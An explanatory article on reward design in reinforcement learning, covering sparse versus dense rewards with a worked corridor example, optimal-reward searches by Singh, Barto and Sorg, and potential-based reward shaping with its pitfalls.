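# Reward design in reinforcement learning: general versus task-specific rewards, and the problem of tuning them by hand

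## What does a reward function do, and what would make it general or efficient?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. The program takes an action, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the long-run total of these numbers. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers, and in most applications a person has to write it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, control robots and steer stratospheric balloons.

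Reward functions are hard to write well. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) explains that a badly specified reward can make a program learn slowly or learn to do something its designer did not intend. Many researchers never face this problem because most published work uses benchmarks, which are standard test environments with predefined rewards. In real applications, according to Roy, reward specification is a major factor in whether a system succeeds or fails.

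### The parts of the problem

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Training changes the policy but normally leaves the reward function fixed.

A corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, can illustrate all of this. The agent starts in cell 3. The state is the agent's current cell, and the two actions are left and right. A wall at the left end keeps the agent in cell 0 if it tries to move left from there. Entering cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

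Researchers model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent learns to maximise the return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

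return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 3 to cell 6 collects its single reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that takes 30 steps to make the same journey gets 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. Without discounting, both journeys would have a return of 1, and the reward would not favour the shorter one. Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 is concerned only with the next reward, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

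The designer also needs a task metric, which is a way to judge the finished agent. For the corridor, it might be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within ten steps. The agent learns from the reward and need never see the metric. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) defines the metric as a score for a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, while a reward function scores one transition at a time. A designer can sometimes, but not always, turn the metric into a reward function. Even the ten-step limit is awkward to express as a reward, since the state in the corridor is only a cell number and doesn't record how many steps have passed. The reward design problem is the search for the reward function whose trained agent scores best on the metric.

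A reward that copies the metric is often sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere and changes only at rare events such as success. The corridor's reward is sparse. A dense reward gives graded feedback at most steps. For the corridor, a designer could give the agent +1 each time it chooses to move right and −1 each time it chooses to move left, whether or not a wall stops it.

### "What", not "how"

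The best-known advice on reward design, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, favours sparse rewards. They write that the reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In chess, for example, the agent should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because an agent rewarded for captures may find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. Sutton and Barto accept hints about how to achieve the goal, but would put them in places such as the agent's initial policy or value estimates rather than in the reward.

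Booth and colleagues quote the maxim and observe that practice seldom follows it, since sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. In a footnote they add that Sutton and Barto disregard it themselves, in an agent named Dyna-Q+. This agent builds a model of its environment as it goes and rehearses moves inside the model between real steps. When it rehearses a move that it has not really tried for τ steps, it replaces the reward r with

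r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant that the designer picks. With κ = 0.01, a move that the agent has left alone for 2,500 steps earns a bonus of 0.5. The bonus has nothing to do with the goal. It is there to make the agent go back and check old assumptions, and it does that job: when Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut in a maze after 3,000 steps, the version without the bonus kept to the old path and Dyna-Q+ found the new one.

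The criticism seems fair, though mild. The bonus is added only during training, and the environment's own reward stays the same. But the reward used in the learning rule no longer reflects only what the designer wants, because it also includes helpful guidance on how to behave while learning.

### What a sparse reward costs

Until the agent first reaches cell 6, every reward it has received is 0, so it has no reason to prefer either direction. If it breaks ties at random, it follows a random walk.

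The lecture slides *First Step Analysis* give the expected time a random walker needs as m(i) = 1 + ½m(i+1) + ½m(i−1). The expected time from cell i is one step plus the average of the expected times from its two neighbours. In the slides, the walk can end at either side, so the solution is i(N − i), which would give 9 steps from the middle of the corridor. The corridor has an exit on only one side, so the walker takes longer on average.

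Let d(i) be the expected number of steps to get from cell i to cell i+1. In cell 0 the walker spends one step and half the time is still there, so d(0) = 1 + ½d(0), which gives 2. From any later cell a wrong move costs a trip back, so d(i) = 1 + ½(d(i−1) + d(i)), which simplifies to d(i−1) + 2. The values run 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12. From cell 3 the walker needs 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 steps on average. For a goal at cell N and a start at cell x, the sum is

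N(N + 1) − x(x + 1).

In *Random Walks*, Sharma sets up the same cell-by-cell addition for a wall that bounces the walker into cell 1 instead of leaving it in place. This lowers the result from 30 to 27.

Distance affects the number of search steps far more than the kind of wall does. With the goal at cell 60 and the start at cell 30, the formula gives 2,730 steps, which is 91 times as many for a journey only ten times as long.

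Finding the goal once is also not the same as having learned the way. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms in the field, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

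The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose that all entries begin at 0, that γ is 0.9, and that the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random when they tie. The first success changes only the entry for moving right from cell 5. In the second episode the agent wanders until it reaches cell 5, which raises the entry for cell 4 above 0. The credit moves back one cell per episode. The first three episodes take 30, 19 and 10 steps on average, and from the fourth onwards the agent walks straight to the goal.

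With the dense reward of +1 for right and −1 for left, the same learner needs to try only one action in a cell to rank both. Trying right raises that action's entry above 0, and trying left lowers its entry below 0, so right ranks higher in either case. The agent therefore goes left at most once in each cell, and it walks straight to the goal from the second episode on.

| Average steps of experience | Start 3, goal 6 | Start 30, goal 60 |
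|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward: until the first success | 30 | 2,730 |
| Sparse reward: until the agent has learned the direct route | 59 | 38,255 |
| Dense reward: until the agent has learned the direct route | about 7 | 61 |

Efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level on the task metric. Here, experience is measured in steps, and the level is a direct walk to the goal. The figure of 38,255 steps somewhat overstates the dense reward's advantage, because plain Q-learning is slow at passing credit backwards. An algorithm that credited the whole route after each success would need far fewer steps, but it would still have to find the goal a first time, which takes 2,730 steps when moves are chosen by coin toss.

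### Three ways to be general

A reward function is general to the extent that it still works when conditions change. Generality is a property of the reward, not of the trained policy, so testing it means training a new agent with the same reward under the new conditions and measuring its performance on the task metric. Three things can change, and a reward that still works after one of them changes may fail after another does.

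The environment can change while the task stays the same. Both corridor rewards still work in a longer corridor, as the table shows. Now suppose a locked door blocks the way into cell 6 and the key is in cell 0. The sparse reward is still correct. A random walker would first succeed after 66 steps on average, 24 to find the key and 42 to cross the corridor. The dense reward now leads the agent to the locked door, where it keeps choosing "right" and collects +1 each time.

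The task can also change. Suppose the goal moves to cell 0 and the wall to the right-hand end. The dense reward now rewards moving away from the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that pushes right for ever earns a return of 10, while an agent that walks to the new goal earns −2.71. The better an algorithm is at maximising this reward, the more reliably its agent fails at the task. The sparse reward carries over unedited, but only if it was written to give 1 for entering the goal cell. A rule that gave 1 for entering cell 6 would be just as sparse, but it would reward reaching the wrong cell. A reward carries over between tasks because it refers to the goal, and being sparse does not guarantee that it does.

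Finally, somebody may change the learning algorithm or its settings. In the corridor, setting γ to 0 makes the agent count only the next reward. The dense reward still works as before, but the sparse reward stops working. The agent learns to move right from cell 5, but no credit ever passes back to cell 4, and later episodes average 19 steps however long training continues. So the sparse reward, which works best when the task changes, works worse than the dense one when the learner is short-sighted. Booth and colleagues grant that γ is formally part of the problem, but they count it among the algorithm's settings because in practice people choose it to make their algorithm work. They call the algorithm, its settings and the environment together the "learning context", which means the same as a learning setup.

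The corridor suggests a trade-off between efficiency and generality. The agent learns quickly from the dense reward because it encodes the answer, "go right", but this reward fails wherever the answer is different. The sparse reward remains correct with a new goal or a locked door because it doesn't specify a route, but the agent has to search. The trade-off doesn't always hold. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away from it would be as fast as "go right" and would still work when the goal moves to cell 0. However, somebody has to supply the distance to the goal, and once the door needs a key, plain distance misleads the agent again. (Potential-based shaping, a formula for adding such hints, avoids changing which policies are best.) Roughly, the more a reward specifies about how to do a task, the faster an agent tends to learn that task, and the fewer other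 tasks, environments and algorithms the reward tends to suit. The seven-cell corridor makes this plausible, but experiments are needed to show how strongly it holds for the rewards that people actually write.

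## Why can an agent do better with a reward that differs from the real goal?

In the corridor, the reward that copied the goal was correct, but the agent learned faster from a hint. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) started from the observation that evolution favours animals that leave offspring, yet animals also find play and exploration rewarding. They used a computer search to find which reward function would serve a learning agent best if only its success over a lifetime counted. The best functions rewarded things that brought no success by themselves, so such hints may be more than a compromise that a designer would drop if the algorithm were better. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) extended the work.

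*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a reward for robot grasping that might combine the gripper's closeness to an object, contact with it and the object's height, though the designer cares only about how reliably the trained agent picks the object up.

### The formula

Singh and his co-authors call the task metric "fitness". The optimal reward is the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness:

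r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], with r ∈ R, E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings. A(r) is the same agent learning from the reward function r.
- R is the set of candidate reward functions.
- E is an environment, and P is the probability distribution from which it comes. P describes the range of environments in which the agent should do well.
- h is the history, meaning everything the agent observes and does over its lifetime in E.
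- F(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number.
- 𝔼 is the average over the draw of the environment and over chance events during the lifetime, and "arg max" picks the r for which this average is highest.

The formula contains one search inside another. The agent searches during its lifetime for behaviour that earns reward, and the designer (or evolution) searches for a reward function that leads such an agent to high fitness.

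Recent papers often use a simpler version. *MLREF* (2026), on reward design with language models, fixes a single environment and uses F to score the trained policy. In the original, F scores the agent's whole lifetime, so every step wasted while learning can lower the reward's score. The original definition of "optimal" therefore already includes efficiency, as well as generality across the environments in P.

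The optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, as long as R includes a "fitness-based" reward, meaning one whose total over a lifetime equals the fitness. If fitness is the number of children, for example, a reward of 1 for each birth is fitness-based. The search can then choose that reward if nothing else in R does better. Sorg (2011) made sure that all his experiments in *The Optimal Reward Problem* met this condition.

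The guarantee concerns an average over P, so the optimal reward can still do worse than the fitness-based one in some environments. It also applies only to the true optimum, whereas a real search estimates fitness from a limited number of simulated lifetimes and may pick a candidate that was just lucky. Someone must also be able to measure F. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, assumes that the search has no access to F, partly because people often refine their idea of a good agent only after watching one. Even when the guarantee holds, it does not show that any reward does strictly better than the fitness-based one.

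### Food in boxes

The Boxes experiment tested this in a 6-by-6 grid. Barriers with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners and stay there for the agent's lifetime. All six possible placements are equally likely. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat.

A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step, after which it is hungry again.

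Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions on a Q-learner with γ = 0.99 that sometimes acted at random. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, regardless of the agent's location. They scored each function by its best result over a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences.

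The experiment had two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so no agent could gain fitness before step 10,000.

The search also covered fitness-based rewards, which can use only two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else. These are the best rewards of each kind:

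| State | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
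| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so rewarding that state rewards opening boxes. In the constant condition, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box while hungry and a negative reward in every other hungry state. In the step condition, the reward is negative in every hungry state, but it is −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. This difference is enough to make opening boxes attractive, because a Q-learner chooses actions by comparing their values.

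The best reward beat the best fitness-based reward in both conditions, and the reason is clearest in the step condition. With the fitness-based reward, a hungry agent gets −0.01 whatever it does, so for 10,000 steps it has no reason to value the boxes. With the best reward, the agent spends those steps running between the boxes and opening them. When food appears, it has already learned how to reach it, and it eats at a nearly constant rate from then on. The other agent eats at a low rate at first and speeds up as it learns that opening a box leads to food.

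The best reward also gives more for a meal when both boxes are open. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk between the boxes takes fewer than ten on average, so in most placements the agent does better to go and eat from the other box than to wait. The agent with the fitness-based reward usually loitered near one box. Some candidate rewards encouraged open boxes too strongly, so the agent kept both open even more often but had too little time left to eat.

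The small penalty for hunger in the fitness-based rewards makes them a fairly strong baseline. The Q-table starts near 0, so the value of any action the agent tries without success falls below 0, leaving untried actions with higher values. A simpler version that gave 0 for hunger did much worse.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how large the advantage would be elsewhere. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile, and they picked the candidate values after trying various rewards in the same environment. The Boxes experiment is good evidence that rewarding something other than the goal can work better, but weaker evidence about how often it does. They did find the same pattern with food and water in the Hungry-Thirsty domain.

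Barto also co-wrote the textbook that advises designers to reward what the agent achieves, not how it achieves it. The 2010 paper keeps this advice as a caution for people who write hints by intuition, but adds that an extensive search can find hints that help.

### What the reward supplies and what the agent learns

Singh and colleagues explain the result as a division of labour between the reward and the learned value function (the Q-table). The reward captures what all the environments share. In Boxes, food always comes from opening a box, so a reward for opening boxes is useful in all six placements. The value function captures what is particular to one environment, such as the route to the two corners that hold the boxes, which the agent has to learn again in each lifetime.

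The experiment's design encouraged this split, because no candidate reward could depend on the agent's location. If the rewards could have used location and the boxes had always been in the same two corners, the best reward might well have been one for walking to those corners, which would have been useless in the other five placements. How general the optimal reward is therefore depends on how varied P is and on what information the rewards in R can use.

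The corridor makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in cell 0 or cell 6, with a wall at the opposite end. The agent starts in cell 3, and its fitness is 1 if it reaches the goal within ten steps and 0 otherwise. To simplify the arithmetic, we replace the Q-learner with a simple planner that can predict where each move leads. It picks the move with the higher immediate reward, or either move with equal probability if the rewards are equal. It can't predict the goal's reward, because the goal's location is hidden until the agent gets there.

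| Reward | Fitness, goal in cell 6 | Fitness, goal in cell 0 | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for right, −1 for left | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sparse: 1 for entering the goal | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Sparse, plus a bonus for entering an unvisited cell | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sparse, plus a bonus that grows with the time since the last visit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the sparse reward, the agent chooses its direction at random at every step, and 353 of the 1,024 possible ten-step sequences reach the goal. The bonus for unvisited cells makes the agent walk straight to one end, because the cell behind it is never new. Half the time the goal is there. Otherwise the agent is at a dead end with no new cell beside it, and it moves at random until it is back in cell 3, next to a new cell. It still reaches the goal within ten steps in 3 cases out of 16, so its overall chance of success is ½ + ½ × 3/16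 = 0.59. In the last row, the agent gets the largest bonus for cells it has never visited and the smallest for cells it visited recently. At the dead end it therefore turns round and reaches the other end on its ninth step.

The two bonuses work equally well for both goals because they reward a way of searching rather than a direction. But a directional reward can do better when the environments vary less. If the goal were in cell 6 nine times out of ten, "go right" would have an expected fitness of 0.90 and would beat the bonus for unvisited cells. The best reward also depends on the task metric. If the agent had to make a hundred trips to a goal that stayed in one place, the bonus in the last row would keep sending it to check the empty end.

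Singh and colleagues found a similar bonus by search in a second experiment. A simulated bird lives in a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm unless it is in the same cell. The best reward was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

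where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Like the bonus in Dyna-Q+, this pays the agent for doing what it has not done lately. Over 10,000 steps, a bird with this reward ate 409 worms on average. A bird that moved at random ate 61, and a bird with a reward for eating alone ate about 1.

### The gain comes from the agent's limits

In the worm experiment, a bird rewarded only for eating, which is exactly what the designer wanted, did worse than one that moved at random. The bird plans with a learned model of its environment, but the model is based on the false assumption that the bird's current observation contains all the relevant information. The bird doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty, and its model keeps predicting food where it has eaten before, so with this reward it gets stuck.

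Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalised this point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. If an agent had unlimited computing power and used its experience in the best possible way, it would achieve as much as any agent could with the designer's goal as its reward. A different reward can therefore help only by making up for some limit of the agent.

One experiment varied such a limit directly by changing how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The corridors were the same, but the bird could see the worm. To plan a route to the worm from anywhere in the grid, the bird needs to look up to eight steps ahead. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, no other reward could improve on the reward for eating. When it could not plan ahead at all, it moved at random whatever its reward was. Between these extremes, a bonus for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, and at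 some depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

A repeat of the experiment used unseen worms and added a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked. This bird averaged 115 worms per 1,000 steps over 200,000 steps. The forgetful bird averaged 75 with the best reward and almost none with the reward for eating. Changing the reward therefore let the forgetful bird eat about two thirds as many worms as the bird with a proper memory.

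The best reward can depend on the agent's limits. In a grid called Dark Room, the agent, a bird, has a sensor that can't tell two cells apart, so its model makes wrong predictions there. In another grid, Windy, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, but its model treats the bird's movements as independent of the worm's location. A bird rewarded only for eating keeps trying the short route and failing. Sorg and his co-authors searched for a reward that combined eating, errors in the bird's model and actions it had rarely tried. The best weights were so similar in the two grids that rounded values of 0.25, −1 and 0.05, respectively, worked in both.

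| Worms per 1,000 steps | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Rounded three-part reward | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best agent that takes the long way round | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The rounded reward carried over because it depends on the agent's errors, not on dark rooms or fans. This suggests that a reward can also be made general by basing it on a weakness the agent has in every environment. Sorg and colleagues rightly call the result small and preliminary. They built both grids themselves and used the same agent in each, and avoiding one troublesome spot solved both problems.

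If the reward makes up for an agent's limits, the best reward should change when those limits do. In Sorg's dissertation, an agent in a grid called Fish-or-Bait can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, which is worth 1. Fishing is harder to learn and takes the agent about 12,000 steps to master. Sorg kept the grid, the algorithm and the designer's preferences the same and searched for the best reward for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. For lifetimes of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured eating fish and penalised eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't be distracted from fishing. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, the switch to fishing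 came later.

This limits generality across learning setups, because a reward that is optimal for its agent and environment can have the wrong sign for the same agent with a longer lifetime. The fitness-based reward never had this problem, but it had another drawback. An agent using it benefited from fishing only if its lifetime was about 40,000 steps or more.

### Would a better learner make reward design unnecessary?

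One objection is that if a different reward only makes up for the agent's weaknesses, a designer could instead remove the weaknesses and reward the real goal.

The objection holds when an agent can plan far enough ahead or learn for long enough. In the corridor, an agent that knew the goal was at one end or the other and could plan nine steps ahead would search both ends with the sparse reward alone, and no bonus would improve its fitness. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that in Boxes, even the simple fitness-based reward would lead the agent to the best policy, given enough time in an unchanging environment and a learning method guaranteed to converge.

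Improving an agent that is still limited can increase the benefit of a different reward. In the planning experiment, the benefit was zero at both extremes and largest somewhere in the middle, so improving a very weak agent may make reward design matter more. Sorg and colleagues found similar evidence in Acrobot, a standard test they did not build. A two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line, and the usual reward is −1 per step until it succeeds. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. This reward helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest, where the agent couldn't use the height information. At many resolutions, changing the reward also helped more than changing the resolution would have.

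A more serious difficulty is the computation needed to find a better reward, which the Boxes experiment did not count. Testing each of 54,000 candidates for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps takes 108 billion simulated steps in the constant condition alone, before any repeats with other learning rates. A single agent could probably have learned the task from the fitness-based reward with a small fraction of that experience. To address this problem, *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of mitigation. "Weak mitigation" means that a better reward exists, however much computation it takes to find. "Strong mitigation" means that a designer with a fixed amount of computing power does better by using part of it to improve the reward than by using all of it to pursue the original goal. Earlier experiments had mostly shown weak mitigation.

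Bratman and colleagues' own agent chooses both its reward function and its actions within a single limit on computing time per decision. They report that it beat conventional agents in the board game Othello and in some simple environments they had designed for the purpose. It relied partly on a faster search method, from Sorg, Lewis and Singh's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), that adjusts the reward while the agent is running. So the objection fails in at least some cases, even when the time spent searching for a reward counts toward the limit.

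A search that takes a lot of work can also be worthwhile if many agents use the resulting reward, as Bratman and colleagues note. Evolution is the extreme case, since every newborn animal inherits rewards selected over countless earlier lives. An engineer who has to repeat the search for each new algorithm, robot or training budget doesn't get this benefit. Whether a search is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how long the reward stays good, and in Fish-or-Bait a somewhat longer agent lifetime was enough to spoil it.

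## When can hints be added without changing the task, and how much do they speed learning?

In the Boxes experiment, a computer search showed which hints helped. A designer who adds a hint by hand usually can't check it this way, and a sensible-looking hint can change which behaviour is best.

Suppose the seven-cell corridor now has γ = 0.99, and the agent still gets 1 for entering cell 6. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right, with no penalty for a step to the left. An agent that walks from cell 3 to the goal collects three bonuses and the goal reward, for a return of 1.28. An agent that starts in cell 4 and steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever collects a bonus on every second step, for a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) = 5.03. The best policy under the new reward therefore never enters the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem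 in 1998 with a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, according to Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

With γ = 0.99, any bonus above about 0.021 makes the loop better than finishing. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.27, so the bonus of 0.1 would have been harmless. Changing only the discount factor can therefore turn a safe hint into one that ruins the task.

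### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that is safe in every environment. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives a number to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward that provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

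The proof is a matter of adding up the hints. Over the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next bracket. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to 0. The agent's return is then its ordinary return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

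In the corridor, let Φ be 0.1 times the cell number, with Φ = 0 in the goal cell. A step from cell 4 to cell 5 now earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095, and the step back costs 0.104. The loop no longer pays:

| Return from cell 4, γ = 0.99 | No hint | 0.1 per step right | Potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Loop between cells 4 and 5 for ever | 0 | 5.03 | −0.40 |

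The potential-based hint lowers both returns by Φ(4) = 0.4, so walking to the goal is still better by 0.99.

With a negative potential, an agent can earn a small surplus by walking a lap. If Φ is −0.1 times the distance to the goal, it earns about 0.004 for each lap from cell 4. Over an endless episode, the laps add up to only 0.2, exactly what an agent collects in hints by walking to the goal. No loop gives the agent an advantage over any other behaviour.

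### Why the last state must have a potential of zero

When an episode ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero only if the last state has a potential of 0. Otherwise, it adds an amount to the agent's return that depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this also applies when the training program cuts an episode off at a step limit.

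Suppose that Φ is the cell number, with 0 in the goal cell, and that each training episode stops after ten steps. An agent that starts in cell 3 and is in cell 5 when the episode stops keeps 5 × 0.99¹⁰ = 4.52, while one that goes straight to the goal gets 0.98 for reaching it. Setting the potential to 0 at the cut-off removes the 4.52 on the last step.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any additive bonus that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. Potential-based bonuses are therefore the only ones certain to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards. A designer who knows the environment can safely use some others, such as the harmless bonus at γ = 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out all the reward changes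 that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

Potential-based hints are therefore more general than most. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes the shaped and unshaped rewards as equivalent in a strong sense, because they have the same optimal policies under any transition dynamics. In the corridor with the locked door, fetching the key is still the best policy under a potential of 0.1 times the cell number, because the hint gives waiting at the door no advantage over other behaviour. The hint still points the wrong way at first, and the agent may well learn more slowly than it would without one.

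### A hint is a first guess at the values

The theorem concerns the policy an agent would end up with after unlimited learning, not how quickly it gets there. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows what a potential does for a Q-learner with a table by comparing two learners. One receives the hints F. The other receives no hints, but every entry for state s in its Q-table starts higher by Φ(s).

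Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates. The first learner's correction to an entry is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner has no Φ terms in its reward, but its table is higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the present one, so the same two terms appear in its correction. Since Φ(s) raises all the actions in a state equally, the differences between actions are the same for both learners. Any agent that chooses by these differences behaves identically either way, and Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual methods choose actions this way.

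A fixed potential is thus a first guess at the values. For these learners, it makes no difference whether the designer puts hints in the initial values, as Sutton and Barto prefer, or in the reward through such a potential.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Ng and his co-authors suggested using it. If Φ = V*, the shaped reward is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action, so the agent can tell good actions from bad ones by their immediate reward alone.

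In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is 1 in cell 5, 0.9 in cell 4, 0.81 in cell 3 and so on. A step to the right gives a reward of 0, and a step to the left from cell 3 gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.15. A Q-learner whose table starts at 0 goes left at most once in each cell. It first reaches the goal after 7.6 steps on average, compared with 30 with the sparse reward.

### Why a perfect potential can still fail

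The average of 7.6 steps depends on the table starting at 0. A correct step to the right earns 0 and leaves its entry at 0, tied with the untried step to the left, so the agent may still make its first mistake in that cell later. If the table starts slightly below 0, one try of either action is enough to make the agent prefer the step to the right. The average then falls to 6.8 steps, the same as with the "go right" reward.

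Müller and Kudenko found that the starting values in a Q-learner's table can matter a great deal. They gave the learner the ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When the table started at 0, the learner improved quickly but took much longer to settle, because of the ties. When it started at −1 or 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps.

The first update explains why. If every entry starts at Q₀, an action's entry rises only if its reward, including the hint, is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. A useful hint should put the rewards for steps towards the goal above this threshold and the rewards for steps away from the goal below it. If all the rewards are above the threshold, the agent repeats whatever it tried first, and if they are all below, it has to try every action before it can rely on the hint.

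Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

This raises each reward by b, except the last one in an episode. If every ordinary step has the same reward r₀, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r₀ moves the line to 0. The shift doesn't change which states have higher potential, and the designer doesn't have to alter the initial values, which is hard to do in a neural network.

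Müller and Kudenko used a potential based on the true distance to the goal in a grid, and tested it with several shifts and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal was rewarded, the learner found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. The mismatched combinations all failed to improve, even though none of them changed the optimal policy.

When each step cost 1 instead, the matching shift worked in some runs and failed in others. With γ = 0.95 and a table that starts at 0, b is 1, which lowers every potential by 20 except where an episode ends. Ending an episode anywhere then earns an extra 20. Some agents got stuck near a place where a step limit had once cut an episode short. They would have recovered with unlimited training, but training is limited in practice.

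The shift also helped with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the potential was the car's speed and each step gave a reward of -1. The predicted shift of 1 gave the best results, and the only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, shifts of 0 or less beat learning without hints, while positive shifts left the agent's performance close to zero.

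A potential can also rise too slowly towards the goal. With γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 0.1 times the cell number, a step right from cell 4 earns 0.05. In the longer corridor, with the goal at cell 60, a step right from cell 30 earns 0.9 × 3.1 − 3.0 = −0.21, even though it brings the agent closer to the goal. Discounting removes a tenth of the next state's potential at every step, and beyond cell 9 this loss exceeds the 0.1 gained by moving right. The formula that worked in the short corridor therefore penalises steps towards the goal in most of the long one. A step left is penalised more, so the agent can still learn the difference, but only by trying both. Müller and Kudenko avoid this problem with potentials that grow exponentially as the agent approaches the goal.

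### How far ahead the agent has to look

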